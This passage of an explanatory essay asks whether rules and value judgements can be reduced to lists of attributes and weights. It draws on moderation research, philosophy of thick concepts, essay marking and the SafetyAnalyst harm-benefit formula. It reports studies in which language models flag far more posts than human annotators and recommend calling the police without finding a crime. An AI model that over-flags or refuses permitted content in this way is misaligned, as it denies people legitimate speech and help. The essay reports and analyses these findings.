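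Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is correct. They point out that many institutions don't require factual findings before a verdict. Juries usually report only the verdict, and justices of the US Supreme Court vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. It is easy to overstate how much more consistent the factual procedure is. Its if-then step always gives the same result for the same facts, but the workers in the study often disagreed about them.

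### Wording and purpose

Leniency is only one way people depart from a rule's wording. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people and four language models short stories about rules. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer brings a well-trained guide dog, which violates only the rule's wording, and another customer brings a badly behaved monkey, which violates only its purpose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each customer broke the rule.

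A rule's wording and its purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by every model. In a set of newly written stories, violating the wording raised people's ratings by about 2.8 points. A checklist with the single attribute "dog present" would flag a guide dog and allow a monkey, so it could be too strict in the first case and too lenient in the second. Raising the standard of proof would not correct either error, because nobody doubts which animal is in the restaurant.

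People rely more on a rule's wording when they have time to think. Nunes and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people had to either answer within 4 seconds or wait 15 seconds before answering. Violating the wording raised the share who said the rule was broken by 48 percentage points under time pressure and by 66 points after the delay. Violating the purpose raised it by 39 and 24 points respectively. This gives some support to the view that people apply rules more literally when they judge carefully, although purpose still mattered after the delay. The people who waited also had to justify their answers in writing, which could account for some of the difference.

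### Language models as judges

A developer can now skip the factual labels and ask a language model directly whether something breaks a rule. Nunes and colleagues found that ratings from four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings across different prompts and rating scales. A direct question can capture some of what a literal checklist leaves out. But repeated answers from the same model varied less than answers from different people, so asking a model many times doesn't show how much people would disagree.

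Language models can also be too strict when asked directly. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models apply the policy of the social network Bluesky to 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Human annotators judged 2.7% of the posts to be violations. Models given only short definitions of each kind of violation flagged far more, and adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged. Some of the apparent harshness therefore comes from incomplete instructions, which a developer can fix without determining how people judge violations.

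The full policy didn't remove the difference. Based on the published precision and recall, Google's Gemini 3.5 flagged about 1.2 times as many posts as the annotators did, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 1.9 times as many. These ratios are imprecise because the annotators found so few violations.

*The Culture Within* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, in which two language models and human annotators judged whether answers fitted a documented cultural norm. The annotators accepted 59% of the answers and the models about 49%. The model was stricter in about 86% of disagreements with an annotator, but there were only about 15 disagreements for each model. Strictness also varies between models. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), open models rated violations of social norms as more wrong than people did, most commercial models gave ratings similar to people's, and Claude rated the violations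 as less wrong than people did.

All three studies compare models with people on the same question, so they don't show whether a model's verdicts match its own factual answers. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) come closer to testing this in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. They showed three models 928 home-security videos and asked in separate requests whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Annotators had identified a theft or break-in in 39.4% of the videos.

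| Model | Said a crime was happening | Recommended calling the police |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | about 45% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | about 45% |

The figures for GPT-4 exclude the many requests it refused. All three models were much more likely to recommend action than to report the fact that would most obviously justify it. Balagopalan and colleagues found the reverse in people. The two results are compatible, because no rule limits calling the police to when a crime is happening, and suspicion can be reason enough. The models are also several generations old. Still, a developer could not have predicted their recommendations from their factual answers.

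No one seems to have directly replicated the original experiment, with people or with language models. Zewe reports that the team wanted to repeat it with experts such as doctors or lawyers. Experts might show a smaller gap, since applying rules to facts is part of their training, but Posner and Saran's results with judges are a reason to doubt it. The original codes were unusually simple, with three visible attributes, no exceptions and no questions about intent. The researchers chose items in which at least one attribute could arguably be present, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary content, most of which clearly breaks no rule.

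## What does a list of attributes miss in a value judgement?

The codes that Balagopalan and colleagues tested mostly concerned visible things, such as a large dog or a short skirt, and people still reported fewer violations than the facts implied. Many real rules depend on qualities that are harder to identify. For example, a platform may ban "demeaning" remarks, and a university may mark essays for "originality". Philosophers and education researchers have found several reasons to doubt that a list of attributes can replace such judgements.

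### Attributes that already contain a judgement

Words such as "cruel", "rude" and "generous" describe an action and evaluate it at the same time. In 1985, the philosopher Bernard Williams called them thick concepts, in contrast to thin ones such as "bad" and "wrong", which evaluate without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that calling an act selfish usually criticises it, but an act is selfish only if the person put their own interests ahead of other people's.

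"Demeaning" is a thick concept too. John McDowell argued in 1981 that the description in such a concept can't be separated from the evaluation. If he is right, a developer can't give reviewers only the description to check. If a neutral description picked out exactly the remarks that people call demeaning, someone with no idea why people object to those remarks could learn it and classify new remarks as well as anyone else. McDowell thinks such an outsider would soon go wrong, because recognising what the remarks have in common requires understanding the objection to them.

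The remark "You're quite clever, for a nurse" is demeaning, and a developer might describe it as praising someone by comparison with a group. "You're quite fast, for a beginner" also fits that description, but most people would find it encouraging. The developer could add that the group must be a profession, but "You're very cheerful, for a tax inspector" would still fit and may be a friendly joke. To correct the description each time, the developer must already know which remarks are demeaning.

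Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka reply that a thick concept can have separate parts even if no neutral description matches it. They take "distributively just" to mean, roughly, that a distribution is good because of certain features of how it shares things out, which the word doesn't specify. Similarly, "demeaning" would mean that a remark is bad because of something in how it treats a person's standing. This may answer McDowell, but it doesn't help the developer much, because whoever fills in the missing features has to make the value judgement.

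Another reply, more useful in practice, is that a neutral pattern might exist even if nobody can put it into words, much as people used the word "water" before they knew about H₂O. A detector trained on thousands of labelled remarks might find that pattern, though philosophers disagree about whether such patterns exist. Even if the detector were accurate, a reviewer could check its output only by deciding for herself whether the remark was demeaning.

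### Features that change sides

A slur is usually evidence that a post is hate speech. But a user might write that a man on a bus shouted a slur at a woman, quote the word, and ask why nobody stepped in. Here the slur is evidence against the man, and leaving it out would weaken the complaint.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that whether a fact counts as a reason depends on context. In an example from *Moral Reasons* (1993), borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. In 1903, G. E. Moore made the related claim that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Even a thick concept such as "frugal" can be praise in one context and criticism in another. It is usually praise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Simon Blackburn's example of someone whose main job is hospitality,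 for whom it is a criticism.

Fixed weights handle such cases badly. Suppose a system gives a slur 3 points, a threat 3 points and a condemnation of abuse −4 points, and removes any post with a total above zero. It removes an attack that uses a slur (3) and keeps the complaint about the man on the bus (3 − 4 = −1). But it also keeps a post that condemns racism and then threatens a politician, which scores −1 as well. A better rule ignores the slur when the writer condemns it and counts threats regardless:

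score = 3 × slur × (1 − condemned) + 3 × threat

Each attribute is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The attack and the threat now score 3 each, and the complaint scores 0.

The objection therefore defeats a simple weighted sum but not every combining rule. Girón and colleagues' decision tree for hate speech, for example, can treat a slur differently depending on whether the speaker endorses the message. But it is hard to know which combinations matter. Ten yes-or-no questions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many for a developer to test by hand.

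Dancy's view implies that any such rule will have further exceptions. For example, a man could send a woman the same slur 20 times a day while claiming to condemn it. The best reply is that a moderation rule only has to work on the posts people actually write, and it can send unusual ones to a person. A developer could also replace "contains a slur" with "uses a slur to attack someone", which nearly always counts the same way. But checking that attribute requires judging the writer's purpose, so some of the difficulty moves from the combining rule into the attribute.

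### Qualities that nobody listed

University teachers often mark essays against criteria they gave students in advance. They score each criterion and use a weighted sum to set the grade. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that this can produce the wrong grade even if the teacher makes no mistakes. A teacher may find an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Sometimes the teacher can trace the difference to a quality that matters a great deal in this essay but isn't on the list.

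Published lists for written work typically contain 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more, so any list of manageable length leaves most of them out. A longer list would still be incomplete, because experienced markers recognise some qualities they can't put into words.

Suppose someone posts a laughing face under every message on a memorial page for a dead child. The posts would pass a moderation checklist for threats, slurs and obscenity, but most moderators would remove them.

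Sadler also reports that when the scores on the criteria don't match their overall impression of an essay, many teachers adjust the scores until the total gives the grade they think the essay deserves. The completed criteria sheet is then a post-hoc explanation. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

There is still good reason to stick to the list, because students who know the criteria can prepare for them, and it seems unfair to mark someone down for something nobody mentioned. Users of a platform could make the same complaint about unwritten rules. As a compromise, reviewers could record an unlisted reason and pass the case to someone with authority to add it to the rules. This would fill gaps in the list as reviewers find them, although the first such case would still need a judgement that no listed attribute supports.

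The objection is also weaker where a list covers everything that matters, which is why Sadler excludes some technical assignments. If the task is to design a method for solving a class of problems, the method's quality may depend only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases.

### Who chooses the attributes and the weights?

Someone has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item counts. Sadler points out that teachers use different criteria for the same kind of essay, and that no accepted principle or evidence determines the choice. Lists for moral questions vary too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines criteria found only in rubrics written by humans or only in rubrics written by language models. It sorts them into 11 kinds, including consequences, duties, care and professional ethics.

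People also disagree about the resulting judgements. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) had 100 people in the United States rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. It deliberately used mostly borderline requests, so the ratings don't show how often people disagree in general. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Personal traits explained only about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. More educated people tended to give lower ratings, and people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ones. These effects are small, so a developer could not work out a person's standards from their demographic profile.

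The ratings don't show why people disagreed. Two people may give the same request different ratings because they expect different consequences, or because they expect the same consequences but value them differently. Better information could resolve the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

A defender of decomposition can reply that people who judge without a list still decide what matters and how much. A moderator who labels a post harmful without giving reasons has made that decision, but nobody else can see it. If the weights are written down, people can at least see what to object to.

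### The case for structured judgement

There is strong evidence that simple formulas can match or beat experts. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reviewed studies in which both predicted a numerical outcome, such as a student's later grades, from numerical information. Formulas with statistically fitted weights did better than expert intuition, and so did even those that gave every factor the same weight.

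One of Dawes's examples is a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In one small study described in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making important predictions would sometimes do better to use a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out.

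Formulas are also more consistent than people. Sadler criticises fixed criteria but also lists well-documented faults in overall marking. An average essay gets a lower mark after several excellent ones, teachers favour students they like, and standards drift over a long marking session. Sadler adds that scores for separate criteria probably have some of the same faults.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a middle course for business decisions. Decision-makers list the main factors in advance, assess each one independently on the facts, and only then form an overall judgement. This makes it harder for a strong first impression to influence everything else. Because the last step is a judgement and not a formula, it can also account for exceptions and qualities that aren't on the list. But nobody can recompute the verdict from the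 assessments.

Written criteria also make a decision easier to contest. A user whose post was labelled "hateful" can do little more than insist that it wasn't. If the recorded reason is that the post targeted a protected group, the user can show that it was about plumbers, who are not a protected group. The user can also argue that the platform's rule is a bad one, though that complaint may need to go to different people. British universities have similar reasons for publishing their marking criteria. *Mark My Words* quotes national guidance that clear information reduces inconsistent marking and the impression of unfairness.

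The success of simple formulas doesn't fully carry over to value judgements. Sadler notes that researchers could test those formulas against an independent outcome, such as a later medical result. There is no such outcome for the quality of an essay or for whether a remark is demeaning, because the only check is another person's judgement. A formula can make such judgements more consistent, but that doesn't show they are right.

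Equal weights are also no longer a neutral default when there is no outcome to predict. Dawes discusses a case where equal weights helped to choose a bullet for the Denver police. Giving equal weight to stopping an attacker and avoiding serious injury is a judgement about how much each matters.

### Adjustable weights for harms and benefits

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a system that makes this kind of position explicit. It decides whether a chatbot can safely answer a request. One language model lists who could be harmed by a helpful answer, through what actions and with what effects, and another does the same for benefits. They label each effect by likelihood, extent and whether it would be immediate. The system then adds up all the effects:

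harmfulness = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

Harms count as positive and benefits as negative, and γ reduces the weight of benefits and of delayed effects. If the total is above zero, the system classifies the request as unsafe. The formula has 28 adjustable weights. Sixteen are for kinds of harmful action (such as deception or self-harm), ten for likelihood and extent, and two for the reductions in γ.

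A developer can set the weights by hand or fit them to examples. Li and colleagues fitted them to 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Defamation received the largest weight, and few people would deliberately rank it above harm to children. The order may partly reflect how many effects the models list for each kind of action, since the formula adds them up. Anyone can see and question the weights, which isn't possible with an ordinary classifier.

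Across six sets of test requests, the system had an average F1 score of 81.2 out of 100, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, a black-box safety classifier, and 81.6 for GPT-4. The average counts every request equally, and more than half of the requests came from one set on which WildGuard did badly. WildGuard scored higher than the system on four of the six sets. It was also faster, taking 0.22 seconds per request compared with the system's 6.12.

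The attributes are harder to check than a bone spur because they are predictions about what an answer could cause. Online workers who reviewed the system's output accepted the people it listed as potentially affected in 77% of judgements, but accepted the harmful effects in only 54%. The system can also miss an important effect. For a request to write a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies, it left out the physical harm to the babies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adding up harms and benefits isn't enough for safe decisions, partly because some values may have no common scale.

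### One request, two verdicts

Li and colleagues show how the system scored the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" The table compares the fitted weights with an invented stricter set, which a service for vulnerable people might use. The stricter set raises the weight on deception by half. The other weights, effects, likelihoods and extents are the same in both columns. The row for smaller effects is calculated from the published total.

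| Effect of answering | Fitted weights | Stricter on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Social harm to people at risk of phishing (high likelihood) | 0.21 | 0.315 |
| Financial loss to people at risk (medium likelihood) | 0.07 | 0.105 |
| Financial loss to businesses (medium likelihood) | 0.07 | 0.105 |
| Three benefits from better information about scams | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| All smaller effects combined | −0.01 | −0.01 |
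| Total | −0.05 | 0.125 |
| Verdict | Safe | Unsafe |

Two moderators could agree on every entry in the first column and still reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about how much a risk of deception should count against the value of warning people. Checking the attributes again would not resolve that disagreement. Raising the weight on the risk of deception by about 15% would be enough to change the verdict.

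Equal weights often work well for prediction because the factors tend to point the same way. Here the harms and benefits point in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, so the weights determine the result. They would matter much less for a request with large harms and hardly any benefits, which would be unsafe under almost any reasonable weights.

Checking the attributes can still settle some disputes. The largest harm in the table is immediate social harm to people at risk. Its likelihood is rated above 70%, which is doubtful for an explanation of phishing. If a reviewer lowers only that likelihood to medium, the harm falls from 0.21 to 0.07 under the fitted weights and from 0.315 to 0.105 under the stricter ones. The totals become −0.19 and −0.085, so both sets of weights now classify the request as safe, and the moderators agree about it even though their values still differ.

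Li and colleagues suggest that a business could make the system stricter by increasing the weight on financial loss. But the 28 weights cover kinds of action, not kinds of effect, so the system would need a new weight for financial loss. Adjustable weights help only if the developer included one for what the user cares about.

### Fitting judgements to one person

A developer can also fit the weights to each person. The *PluriHarms* researchers, several of whom had worked on SafetyAnalyst, tested this with their 100 raters. They fitted the weights to each person's ratings of 100 requests and predicted that person's ratings of the other 50. For comparison, they had GPT-4.1 predict the same ratings, using either the first 100 ratings as examples or a written summary of the values those ratings seemed to express. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing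 gives 0.386.

| Method | Using average ratings | Using the person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst's weights | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of values | 0.260 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4.1 with example ratings | 0.254 | 0.196 |

Using a person's own ratings improved every method, which suggests that people differ consistently, not just by chance. But SafetyAnalyst's personal weights predicted ratings less accurately than GPT-4.1 did with no examples (0.263). The most accurate method gives no readable account of what the person cares about, and summarising their values in words lost some of the useful information. Weights that people can inspect currently lead to much larger errors, at least on borderline requests like these.

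In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) fitted the attributes to each reader. They asked 1,079 people in the United States which of 19 values, such as equality, tradition and humility, they saw in posts from the social network X. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for others but did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some read the post as a reminder not to judge people by appearances. People can therefore disagree about which values a post expresses before they weigh those values against each other.

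To predict what a particular reader would see in a post, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts. They then picked 25 questions, such as how strongly a certain post reflects tradition, that captured most of the disagreement. New users answer these questions once. A separate model for each value combines their answers with a language model's estimate of what most people would see in the post, and predicts a rating from 0 to 6.

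The researchers measured agreement by comparing how two sets of ratings ranked the 19 values.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The personalised model predicted a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. Most of the improvement over the original GPT-4o came from training it on posts that people agreed about, and personalisation added a smaller gain. All the correlations are low, partly because many posts express hardly any values, so a one-point difference on a single value can change the ranking a lot.

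Personal predictions suit decisions that affect only one reader, such as which posts to show in their feed. They don't settle whether a platform should remove a post, because removal affects everyone. The platform can use them to estimate how many people would object and why, but it still has to choose one standard and defend it to people who disagree.
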